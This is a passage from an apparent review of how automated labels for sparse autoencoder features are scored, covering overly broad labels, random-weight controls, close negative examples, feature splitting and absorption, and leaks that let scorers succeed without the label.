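The audit counts labels that are too broad together with labels that are too narrow, under the heading "sensitivity", and gives no separate figures, so the 38% is not an estimate of how many labels are too broad. Parkhamchuk and Payne mention the "vaguely-correct broadness" of Delphi's labels when comparing them with another system's, which suggests that broad labels were a familiar error. But the example in the first row of the table is a label that missed part of the pattern.

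The number of broad labels could also be higher than seven, because the categories overlap. "Short substrings" is a wrong description of tokens ending in "u", but it could just as well count as too broad, because it covers many of those tokens along with a great deal of other text.

With only 50 features in the sample, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 26% to 52% for all failures and 7% to 26% for labels that were too broad or too narrow. These intervals assume a random sample, but the audit took the first 50 features. *SAEVerbalizer* reports that, in another autoencoder, good labels were more common among lower-numbered features. If the same is true here, the audit underestimates the failure rate.

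The judgments could also be biased toward finding failures. Parkhamchuk and Payne don't mention blinding or a second, independent rating, and they were building a system to correct the failures they were looking for. The criteria are also strict, since a label could fail for being long or for leaving out an effect on the output.

The audit didn't select labels by score, but Delphi's labels scored well in the same project, averaging 85% on detection and 79% on fuzzing across 27 features. The label for the feature that predicts words about applications failed the audit despite scoring 85.5% on detection.

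Parkhamchuk and Payne call two other labels from the project broad, but their scores were very different. "Month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% on detection and 99% on fuzzing, while "function words in narrative text" scored 39% and 68%. Detection would probably penalise only the second label, since nearly every passage contains function words such as "the" and "of". Parkhamchuk and Payne don't say whether either label is broader than its feature, and the first may be correct.

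### Controls with random components

Researchers can also look for undeserved scores by testing labels where there should be little to describe. Paulo and colleagues ran two such controls. They gave features labels that belonged to other features, and they had the explainer label the features of an untrained autoencoder with random weights.

| Labels tested | Median fuzzing score (middle half) | Median detection score (middle half) |
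|---|---|---|
| Labels assigned at random | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |
| Labels for an untrained autoencoder | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) |
| Labels for a trained autoencoder | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |

The first control shows that a label has to be related to its feature to score well, but not that it has to be specific. Suppose the label "text about science" were assigned to a feature for football instead of the one for enzymes. It would cover no more of the active passages than of the inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy would fall from 0.975 to about 0.5 or slightly less. Randomly assigned labels would score near 0.5 even if every label in the collection were too broad for its own feature.

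The second control is more informative because the explainer saw the passages that activated each feature and could have chosen a broad label to fit them. If it could always find a broad label that scored well, the untrained autoencoder would have scored far above 0.55. A broad label evidently scores well only when the activating passages have something in common, which random passages lack.

A more recent comparison found much higher scores for partly random autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is on a piece of text, and a decoder, which uses the active features to reconstruct the model's internal activity. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with one component kept at or near its random starting values. In one version, the decoder's values could change only slightly during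 training. Labels for that version's features had a mean score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Detection only tests whether a label predicts when a feature is active. Activation depends on the encoder, which was trained in this version, so the features could respond to coherent kinds of text and their labels could deserve high scores. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the decoder and the activation thresholds, only about 30% of the labels scored above 0.7. A label can score 0.7 without fitting its feature closely, for example by covering half of the activating passages and 10% of the random ones.

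Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high label score isn't enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They don't attribute the high scores to broad labels, and their test wasn't designed to detect such labels. It used 50 activating passages and 50 random inactive ones for each of 200 features, in a single run. Some of the labels they present sound general, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities" and a label for words that express kindness. But the measurement label would be correct if its feature were active on measurements and quantities of every kind.

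### Is there a more recent estimate?

*SAEVerbalizer* (August 2026) provides the nearest recent figure, from a manual check of 200 randomly chosen features from an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the passages that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. The other 45 had a clear pattern, but the label on Neuronpedia was inaccurate for 22 of them, or about half (95% interval roughly 35% to 63%).

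This check has a better sample than the 50-feature audit, but it doesn't separate broad labels from other inaccurate ones, and its labels weren't selected by score. It also doesn't describe the labels of the 155 features without a clear pattern. These features could account for many broad labels, because an explainer summarising unrelated passages might well produce very general wording. Their labels could equally describe only a few of the passages.

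*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives a similar figure from a more selective sample. The researchers trained an explainer using existing labels as the correct answers. They then examined 100 of its outputs that scored zero and traced 43.5% of the errors to poor existing labels. A bad label makes a score of zero more likely, so this sample will contain more bad labels than usual, and the figure can't be taken as the rate among all labels. The paper's example of a poor label is also wrong rather than too broad. It described technical terms, but the feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not".

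Paulo and colleagues cite two 2024 works as showing that a "significant fraction" of labels can't distinguish a feature from very similar ones, but they don't give a number. This finding is closer to the question of breadth.

Huang and colleagues therefore provide the only figures here that combine a high score with a separate measure of precision. The labels they tested date from 2023 and describe neurons, and labels for autoencoder features may do better or worse. A feature that responds to only one concept should be easier to label precisely than a neuron that responds to several. But features are also active on a narrower range of text, so an equally general label is less precise.

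The studies also can't be combined into one estimate, because they count different errors and a high score in one may not be a high score in another. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) says in its subtitle that "pipeline choices dominate autointerpretability score variance". A direct estimate would not need a large experiment. Huang and colleagues' test for false positives uses 20 sentences per label, so repeating it on 300 high-scoring labels for autoencoder features would take 6,000 sentences.

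## Does a more specific label have to miss more of what activates the feature?

The obvious way to fix a label that is too broad is to add a condition. For example, "words for movement" becomes "words for movement back", which no longer covers passages about trains leaving or children running. Adding a condition can't make a label cover anything new, so recall either falls or stays the same. Precision can rise or fall.

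Suppose a condition added to the label removes a share *a* of the true positives and a share *d* of the false positives. The new recall is (1 − *a*) times the old recall. The ratio of true to false positives changes by a factor of (1 − *a*)/(1 − *d*), so precision rises only if *d* is larger than *a*. If *a* is zero, the condition removes only text that doesn't activate the feature, so precision rises and recall stays the same.

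The next table uses the earlier example of 100 passages, 10 of which activate a feature for going back. It adds three different conditions to the label "words for movement". The counts are invented.

| Label | Activating passages covered (of 10) | Inactive passages covered (of 90) | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words for movement | 9 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Words for movement back | 9 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
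| Words for soldiers moving back | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Words for movement by train | 1 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Only the label about soldiers involves a trade-off, since it gains precision but loses seven of the nine activating passages. "Movement back" gains as much precision without losing any passages. The condition about trains is unrelated to the feature and lowers both measures.

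Rewriting a label can make it narrower and also increase its recall. Replacing "words for movement" with "returns to an earlier place or state" excludes the departing trains but adds the passage about the term "regression".

*SAEExplainer* describes a feature for which there seems to be no trade-off between specificity and coverage. A baseline label for the feature referred to third-person singular verbs, but texts written to fit that label did not activate it. The label from the paper's own explainer was the word "Hates" in film titles. If that is right, the narrower label excludes thousands of verbs without missing anything that activates the feature. But writing texts to fit a label tests only its precision, so this comparison can't rule out that the feature is also active on text that the new label misses.

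### Labels written from strong and weak activations

An explainer has to work out the right condition from its examples. Paulo and colleagues tested how the choice of examples affects the label, using more than 500 features. They showed the explainer either the passages with the strongest activations, a random sample of all activating passages, or a sample drawn evenly from each tenth of the activation range. They scored each label on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 inactive ones.

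| Passages given to the explainer | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score | Median embedding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random sample | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Every tenth of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Labels based on the passages that activated the feature most strongly were shorter and more specific. With these labels, the scorer was better at rejecting inactive passages but recognised fewer of the activating ones, especially where the activation was weak. Labels based on passages from the whole range of activation strengths also lost accuracy on weak activations, but the loss was smaller, and some were too broad.

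Paulo and colleagues point out that testing only the strongest passages would have hidden these losses. Top-and-random sets have much the same weakness because they contain few weak activations, so a label that is too narrow can pass such a test as easily as one that is too broad.

Sampling the whole range has a small advantage, 0.04 on fuzzing and 0.02 on detection, and embedding scores favor sampling the strongest passages. Scores vary much more from label to label, with the middle half of scores spanning about 0.2 for every kind of sample. The test was also better at measuring what the specific labels lost than what they gained. It sampled the whole activation range, so it could detect most of the text they missed. But its inactive passages were random, so it could detect false positives only from labels broad enough to fit unrelated text. If the inactive passages had resembled the activating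 ones, the specific labels might have scored higher than the broad ones.

The feature itself can also make weak activations hard to describe. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders with transcoders, similar networks that learn to predict a model component's output from its input. In both cases, the explainer received four passages from each tenth of the activation range. Labels for transcoder features lost accuracy more slowly as activations got weaker, and they had fewer false positives. On one small model, the average detection score was 78.7% for a transcoder and 70.2% for an autoencoder of the same size.

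The labels for transcoder features were therefore better at covering weak activations and at excluding inactive text, with the same explainer and sampling. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose suggest that these features probably stay closer to a single concept from their weakest activations to their strongest. If a feature's weak activations have little to do with its strong ones, a label has to leave out the weak ones or be broad enough to include both.

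### A broad label that won and a vague one that lost

Paulo and colleagues give two examples in which the same change in sampling had opposite effects. In the first, the label based on the strongest passages was about "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects one thing from another. The label based on the whole range covered separation in space or time, with "buffers, zones, or cushions" as examples, and added "buff, buffs, or Buffy", the last a television heroine.

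| Feature | Source of the label | Subject of the label | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | Strongest activations | Buffers that separate or protect | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffer | Whole range | Separation, and words such as "buff" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Strongest activations | Food, eating and leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | Tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

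The broader label scored clearly higher for the buffer feature. The narrow label had a detection score of 0.74. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, that means it covered about 48% of the activating passages if it made no false positives. On the same assumption, the broader label covered 86%.

The words in the broader label suggest that the feature responds to the letters "buff" and that the passages that activated it most strongly happened to be about buffers. If so, the best label might be "words that begin with 'buff'". It would cover Buffy and leave out zones and cushions, which probably don't activate the feature. Random passages seldom mention cushions, so including cushions barely lowered the broader label's score.

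For the food feature, the explainer missed the common subject and described the grammar around the active tokens, apparently because the sample was wider. The resulting label fits the inactive passages about as well as the activating ones, so its vagueness didn't help its score, unlike the breadth of "text about science" for the enzyme feature.

Paulo and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate two kinds of failure, so the examples don't show how often each kind happens, but they do show that neither way of sampling suits every feature. One could write both labels and keep the one with the higher score. Writing the extra labels would cost about $200 for a million features, and most of the total cost would come from scoring them. This would pick the better label in both examples, but it wouldn't remove the cushions.

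### Does the feature respond to everything a good label covers?

False positives can also come from the feature rather than the label. Suppose a feature is active on half of all sentences about watermelons and no others, with no pattern to which half. The label "watermelons" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so it looks too broad. But narrowing it to "watermelons in recipes" would exclude the same share of active and inactive sentences. Precision would stay at 0.5 and recall would fall, so "watermelons" is the better label.

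Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) defines a feature's sensitivity as the likelihood that it is active when a concept is present. If the label names that concept, the feature's sensitivity is the label's precision. To measure sensitivity, Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text for their relevance to four concepts, each already matched with a feature of an earlier model. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare to test. For the other three concepts (brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions), the matching feature was inactive on most of the relevant snippets. For example, Claude gave 10 out of 10 to a passage about how scars stop nerve fibres from growing, but the brain-science feature was inactive throughout it.

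Anthropic presents these results as preliminary. They could mean that "brain science" is too broad a label for a reliable feature, or that the feature misses text it should respond to. Anthropic found another feature that tended to be active near the word "brain", often where the first was inactive. Several features may therefore each cover part of the topic, and each would then need a narrower label. But Anthropic could not account for all the relevant snippets this way.

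Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided part of this ambiguity by leaving out the label. They collected 15 activating snippets for each feature and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of those ten texts that activate it. In early trials they also gave the model an automated label, and the texts it wrote activated the feature less often. After reading samples, they believed some of the labels were too general and imprecise.

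They applied the method to an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features. Most of the 2,061 features they tested were reliable. Among the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Some of the 82 may have scored low by chance, because each feature was tested on only ten texts. A feature that is active on 70% of similar texts would still get 0.5 or less about 15% of the time.

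A low value could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable texts. Tian and colleagues had people compare 102 texts with activating examples, without telling them where each text came from. All the features had interpretability scores of at least 0.9.

| Text to judge | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New texts that failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples |
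| Real activating texts | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Texts written for a different feature | 16 | All "unrelated" or "weakly related" |

The new texts did almost as well as the real ones, but the samples were small, so the true gap could be as large as about 20 percentage points. At least one of the researchers helped with the ratings, though the blinding makes this less of a concern.

A harder problem is that the raters judged similarity from a few examples, much as an explainer does. If a feature depends on a condition that those examples don't make obvious, the raters may miss it too. The feature would then be reliable, and a more specific label possible. Tian and colleagues suggest using the generated texts to study where a feature's boundary lies. Such a study could look for a condition that separates the texts that activate the feature from those that don't.

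Average sensitivity fell as autoencoders grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for how often features are active, and it appeared in all seven types of autoencoder they tested. Even a label that describes the activating text perfectly would therefore tend to be less precise in a larger autoencoder. These averages cover only features that were active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still responded to shortened passages. These conditions excluded 79% of the features in the largest autoencoders and 51% in the smallest, so the averages are weak evidence about rare features or those that need a long context.

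*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used paraphrases to study rarer features. Its autoencoders for GPT-2 allow only a fixed number of features, the active budget, to be selected at once. When the researchers increased the number of features and the budget together, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common features stayed above 0.95. When they varied the two separately, raising the budget from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while changing the total number of features had little effect.

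They attribute the losses to the selection cutoff. A feature that barely makes the cutoff on the original text can miss it when the wording changes slightly. Of the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Changing the training to protect features near the cutoff raised rare-feature sensitivity by 8.8 percentage points, so retraining the autoencoder can fix some errors that rewriting the label can't.

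This result partly conflicts with Tian and colleagues' finding of higher sensitivity when more features were active at once. They averaged over all the features they kept, mostly in a different type of autoencoder, and used new texts instead of paraphrases. Huang, Jiang and colleagues call features rare if they are active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, but most features in Paulo and colleagues' autoencoders are active far less often. A paraphrase can also remove the word that a feature responds to. The feature should then be inactive, and a label that describes only the meaning is too broad.

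### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when one feature of a small autoencoder corresponds to two or more in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". The label "starts with L" is too broad for either. Adding "lower-case" or "capital" makes it specific enough without losing recall, because the boundary between the features is easy to describe.

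In absorption, a general feature stops responding in certain cases because a more specific feature has taken over its role. In an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that is active on most tokens starting with "S" but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word is active instead.

This happens because the autoencoder is trained to use few features at a time. Every "short" starts with "S", so representing the word in full would take both the "short" feature and the general "starts with S" feature. The autoencoder can use just one by including the first letter in the "short" feature and leaving the general feature off. Chanin and colleagues checked that the model gets the letter from the "short" feature. Switching that feature off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After they removed the part of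 the feature that represents "starts with S", switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect.

The researchers also reproduced absorption in a simulation with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one clean feature for each. When one concept occurred only together with another, the feature for the more general concept stopped activating whenever the specific one was present. The researchers also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones.

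For the general feature, "starts with S" is a natural label, but it has false positives. The label "starts with S, except 'short'" would in principle be more precise without missing more of what activates the feature, but there may be far too many exceptions to list. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that each absorbing feature accounts for only about 1% of the tokens that the general feature misses. The absorbing features also aren't always subsets of the general concept. One of them is active on 4,379 tokens, only 56% of which start with "s".

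A miss counts as absorption only if another feature is active in place of the general one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* found almost no correlation (0.15) between how many tokens the general features missed and how much absorption occurred. Low sensitivity therefore doesn't show that absorption is the cause.

The number of features active at once can also change how a label fails. Chanin and colleagues measure how well a feature predicts the first letter, so their precision is the label's recall and vice versa. When few features were active at once, first-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall. The label "starts with S" would cover nearly everything that activates such a feature, but also much that doesn't, so it would look too broad. When many features were active, precision tended to be low and recall high, so the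 same label would be precise but miss more of what activates the feature.

Sometimes a split has no boundary that anyone can name. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this incoherent splitting in *DECODE* and give the example of two features that are active on arbitrary subsets of mathematical terms. Each looks coherent by itself, so judging features one at a time doesn't reveal the problem. In their system, researchers compare pairs of similar features before judging the labels, because a low score can come from a bad feature as well as a bad label. If two such features divide the terms evenly, the label "mathematical terms" has a precision of 1 for the pair but only 0.5 for each feature, and no added condition will raise the precision for either feature alone.

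## Do negative examples that resemble the positives expose broad labels?

Adding the right condition to a label raises its score only if the test contains text that the condition would exclude. Random negatives rarely include such text. Suppose a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "can't". A close negative would be "the bus stop was empty", which contains "stop" but doesn't activate the feature.

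The next table compares three labels on 100 activating passages, 60 with "don't stop" and 40 with "can't stop". It assumes that none of the 100 random negatives contains "stop" and that all 100 close negatives do.

| Label | Balanced accuracy, random negatives | Balanced accuracy, close negatives |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 0.80 | 0.80 |

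The broad label scores as well as the correct label and better than the narrow one when the negatives are random, but no better than guessing when they resemble the positives.

### Four ways to find close negatives

The simplest method is to search a corpus for the token that activates the feature and keep the passages where the feature is inactive. This doesn't require a language model. If the label is just a word, the search results are a sample of everything the label covers, so the share of them that activate the feature estimates the label's precision. Suppose the feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "can't", which is one occurrence in ten. A random 100 occurrences would then include about ten active ones, enough to estimate the precision at between about 5% and 18%. An equally narrow estimate would take thousands of random negatives. But the method needs a token to search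 for, and a feature for a topic may be active on hundreds of different words.

A tester can use an embedding model to find negative examples that resemble the positives in meaning. The model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The tester looks up the passages whose lists are closest to those of the activating passages and keeps the ones where the feature is inactive.

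Paulo and colleagues suggest using the autoencoder itself to find negative examples that resemble the positives. When a feature is active, it adds a pattern, called its decoder direction, to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's internal activity. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The tester finds the features whose directions are most similar to the original feature's, then collects passages that activate one of these neighbours but not the original. The idea comes from feature splitting. For example, the neighbours of a feature for "don't stop" may include one for bus stops.

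Finally, a language model can write the negatives by producing texts that fit the label. The tester runs these texts through the model under study and keeps those that don't activate the feature. Huang and colleagues did this by having GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that a label covers.

The table applies all four methods to the label "stop".

| Method | Likely negatives | Does "stop" cover them? |
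|---|---|---|
| Same token, other context | "The bus stop was empty" | Yes, always |
| Similar embedding | "Never give up", "keep on going" | Mostly not |
| Similar decoder direction | "Stop the car", or "don't worry" | Depends on the neighbour |
| Written by a model from the label | "We made a short stop in Leeds" | Yes, if the model follows the label |

Choosing negatives by embedding similarity may fail here because it ranks passages that share the meaning of "don't stop" above passages that share the word "stop". It would be better at exposing a label such as "encouragement to continue", which also passes a test with random negatives. Choosing them by decoder direction has a similar weakness. If the nearest neighbour is a feature for "don't", its passages are close to the activating text, but the label "stop" correctly excludes most of them.

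A negative can therefore closely resemble the activating text and still not test the label, because the label has to cover the negative to be tested by it. Only model-written negatives start from the label, so they test a topic label like "text about science" most directly. But the model's examples don't reflect how common each kind of text is, so the label's failure rate on them isn't its error rate on ordinary text.

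### Evidence on close negatives

Paulo and colleagues proposed the decoder method without testing it, and their conclusion lists the choice of inactive examples as one thing that needs refinement. They support the proposal by citing two 2024 works on labels that don't distinguish similar features. This support is harder to check because their reference list gives both works the same title and web address, those of a post by Goodfire, an interpretability company. The names on one entry match EleutherAI's post on automated labelling, which is probably the work they meant.

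*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper by George Ma, Samuel Pfrommer and Somayeh Sojoudi, evaluates labels using negative examples that resemble the positives. It argues that automated labels tend to be too broad and ignore polysemanticity, meaning that one feature can respond to several unrelated things. Its abstract reports that choosing negative sentences by their similarity is a more effective way to falsify labels and exposes biases in existing methods, but it does not give the size of these results.

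The paper also gives labels a structure made of components and uses a tree-based explainer to refine them over several rounds. According to the abstract, both changes improve the labels.

Splitting a label into components could make it less broad, because a single phrase that covers two unrelated things often has to be very general. The "days of the week" neuron was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". The phrase "names" would cover both groups and much other text. A label with two components, "days after 'on'" and "technology companies after 'on'", would cover far less. A tester could also look for close negatives to each component separately to find out which one is too broad.

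If an explainer refines a label over several rounds and sees the negatives that the label got wrong, it can add exceptions for those sentences without finding what separates positives from negatives in general. The final score should come from negatives that the explainer has never seen.

### A test of the label "reasoning"

Ma and Sojoudi later worked on a test of one very broad label. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, examined features that earlier work would have called reasoning features. The version for the ICML 2026 conference has the title *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

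Researchers usually find such features by comparing text in which a model or person reasons step by step with ordinary text, and picking the features that are much more active on the reasoning. Ma and colleagues did this with 1,000 texts of each kind, cut into chunks of 64 tokens. They ranked features by Cohen's d, the difference between the two average activations divided by the standard deviation of the activations, and kept the top 100. They did this for 22 combinations of model, layer and set of reasoning texts.

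This selection has the same weakness as a test with random negatives. Step-by-step reasoning contains words such as "wait" and "let" more often than ordinary text does, so the selection would also include a feature that responds only to those words.

To check for this, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried several methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text or adding short phrases. The table adds up the results for the 14 configurations in the main text, with 100 features each.

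| Largest effect of the inserted tokens | Cohen's d | Share of the 1,400 features |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

Between 45% and 90% of features showed at least a small effect, depending on the configuration. The classification uses whichever insertion method had the strongest effect on each feature, which makes an effect more likely to be found, so the 44% of features with a large effect is the more reliable result.

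For the features with a negligible effect, Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to write counterexamples. They gave it the feature's strongest tokens and passages, and it proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of text. The first matched the proposed pattern but contained no reasoning, such as a complaint starting with "Okay" about a noisy coffee machine. The second kept the content of the reasoning passages that had activated the feature but changed the words and style.

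A text without reasoning counted if it activated the feature at more than half of the highest level seen on the original reasoning passages. A paraphrase counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that level. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three of each. None of the 248 features tested met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The model classified 236 with high confidence as responding to something else, often phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

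Only the paraphrases show that the label "reasoning" is too broad for these features. Ma and colleagues treat a feature as a detector of reasoning, so they count a paraphrase that doesn't activate it as a false negative. For the label, the same paraphrase is a false positive, because the label covers it and the feature is inactive. The label also misses some of what activates these features, since the inserted tokens and the coffee-machine text activate them without being reasoning.

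Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features like these. In their simplified model, a reasoning passage has one steady cue, such as the word "wait", plus a large remainder that varies between passages and is spread over many directions. Training for sparsity penalises every direction in use. In the simplest case, it shrinks each coordinate by a fixed amount *t* and sets any smaller than *t* to zero.

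Suppose the cue has strength 1, and the remainder has a typical total strength of 1 spread evenly over 100 directions, so that each direction has a typical strength of 0.1. If *t* is 0.3, the cue keeps a strength of 0.7. A coordinate of the remainder survives only when it is three times its typical size, which happens about 0.3% of the time. Ma and colleagues' bound implies that less than 0.3% of the remainder's energy (its squared size) is left. The autoencoder therefore keeps the word and loses nearly everything else about the reasoning. Ma and colleagues present this argument as motivation for their experiments, since it assumes an ideal set of directions and leaves out how autoencoders learn.

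The search for counterexamples may be too strict a test. Three failures in ten rounds prove that exceptions exist but don't show how common they are. The general feature for "starts with S" would fail in the same way if Gemini happened to try "short", although the label fits most of what such a feature does. Running the same search on features with well-established labels would show how often a good label passes. A different judge would also help, since Gemini proposed the patterns, wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification. The evidence against "reasoning" is still fairly strong because most of the features responded to inserted tokens, a test that doesn't depend on Gemini. But Ma and colleagues note that reasoning could be spread over many features, which tests of single features can't rule out.

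### When close negatives lower a correct label's score

When a test includes close negatives, a label's score depends partly on how many the tester chose to include. Suppose a feature is active only on text about enzymes, and its label is "text about science". The label covers about 5% of random negatives. If it also covers every close negative, and *c* is the share of negatives that are close, its false-positive rate is about *c* + 0.05(1 − *c*).

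| Share of close negatives | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.975 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.525 | 0.74 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Every row uses the same label, which has a precision of 2% in ordinary text. A tester can't calculate that precision from any of these scores without also knowing how common each kind of negative is. Reporting separate results for random and close negatives avoids hiding the choice of mixture in a single number.

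Autoencoders also become harder to compare. If a larger autoencoder splits concepts more finely, each feature will tend to have closer neighbours, and the decoder method will produce harder negatives. The larger autoencoder's labels could then score lower than a smaller one's even if both sets were equally precise in ordinary text.

Close negatives also make the score of a broad label noisier. With 20 negative passages, the standard error of the true-negative rate is 0.11 for a label that covers half of the close negatives and 0.05 for a label that covers 5% of random negatives.

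Some close negatives may actually activate the feature. The passages most like the activating ones are also the most likely to activate the feature weakly, and they count as negatives if the test's threshold is above zero. Suppose this happens with 20 of 100 close negatives. A label that correctly describes everything that activates the feature will cover all 20, so its balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9. If the positives are all strong activations, a narrower label that leaves out the weak ones would score 1, so the test would favor a label that is too narrow.

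Ma and colleagues' thresholds reduce this problem. Activations between 5% and 50% of the highest level don't count as evidence in either direction, so a weak response can't be mistaken for no response. An ordinary scoring set could use a similar gap by leaving weakly activating passages out of the negatives and testing them separately as positives.

Short passages can also cause errors. Paulo and colleagues record activity over stretches of 256 tokens but show the scorer only 32 of them. If the window starts at "stop", the "don't" before it is missing, and the scorer can't distinguish an activating passage from a close negative even with a perfect label. If the active token is equally likely to be anywhere in the window, this would affect about 3% of the activating passages for "don't stop". It would affect many more if the feature depended on something several sentences back. The problem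 doesn't show up with random negatives, because the scorer can reject them without the missing context.

A correct label can also fail because the feature has no clear boundary. For Kim and colleagues' two features that split mathematical terms arbitrarily, the decoder method would probably draw each one's negatives from the other. Those negatives would all be passages with mathematical terms, so the label "mathematical terms" would cover every one and score 0.5, although no better label exists. A low score on close negatives therefore means only that the label doesn't separate the feature from its neighbours. To find out whether a better label could, someone has to look for a condition that separates them.

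### Negatives that give away the answer

Any rule for choosing or marking negatives can make them identifiable without the label. Chen's middle-token rule, which does not use the label, scored 0.979 on Neuronpedia's fuzzing passages, higher than the language models that read the label, although Chen had to reconstruct the marks.

Removing one trace from the passages can leave another. Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma 2 2B use longer passages in which the strongest activation can be anywhere, and the middle-token rule scored only 0.552 on them. But inactive passages averaged 19.9 marks and activating ones averaged 9.2. A rule based on the number of marks scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models, though only 12 features had such runs.

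Chen derives a limit for rules that read only the marks: their balanced accuracy can't exceed (1 + *D*)/2. Here *D* is the total variation distance between the marks on activating and inactive passages, which is the largest difference in how often any property of the marks occurs in the two groups. If a certain mark appears in 96% of activating passages and in no inactive ones, *D* is at least 0.96 and a rule can reach 0.98. If the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, *D* is zero and every such rule scores 0.5. A tester could make the distributions match by giving each inactive passage the marks of a random activating passage of the same length. Chen proposes this fix but didn't build a test set with it.

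If the activating passages come from the web and a language model wrote the negatives, a scorer could also tell the two groups apart by style. Having the same model write texts for both groups and then sorting them by whether they activate the feature would remove most of that difference.

A shuffled-label control can detect such leaks, since any accuracy above chance with other features' labels must come from the passages. Chen ran this control on simulation but not on fuzzing, so it doesn't show how much the fuzzing scorers relied on the marks. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers. On natural text from 49 features, its average correlation was 0.331 when it was given the real labels and 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones. On OpenAI's 400 neurons, the averages were 0.197 and 0.017. Jev's scores evidently depended on the labels in both cases.

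Chen also tested whether position cues change which features score best. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's centred passages had a rank correlation of 0.732 with its scores on natural text and 0.512 with the scores of a rule that always predicts the middle token. By a criterion set in advance, these correlations didn't show that the cue had reordered the features. But the test was not very sensitive. On artificial rankings, it detected reordering every time only when position made up at least 70% of the mixture.

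Leaks matter more when someone trains a scorer on the leaky data. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features. The same kind of model trained without labels reached 0.438, or 83% of that. On natural text, the model trained with labels fell to 0.193. Training on such data does little to make a scorer sensitive to whether a label is too broad, since most of its score doesn't depend on the label.

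Current versions of Delphi have a different kind of leak, in which the explainer sees some of the test passages. The software resets its random seed before choosing examples for the explainer and again before choosing test examples. In Chen's reconstruction, the explainer had already seen ten of the 50 test passages for every feature. This overlap can favor labels that fit those passages closely, including labels that are too narrow.

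This control doesn't detect broad labels, and neither do Paulo and colleagues' randomly assigned labels. A stricter control would swap labels between features with similar decoder directions. If "stop" scored as well on the feature for bus stops as on the feature for "don't stop", the score would not be evidence that the label describes either feature in particular.

### How much depends on the draw

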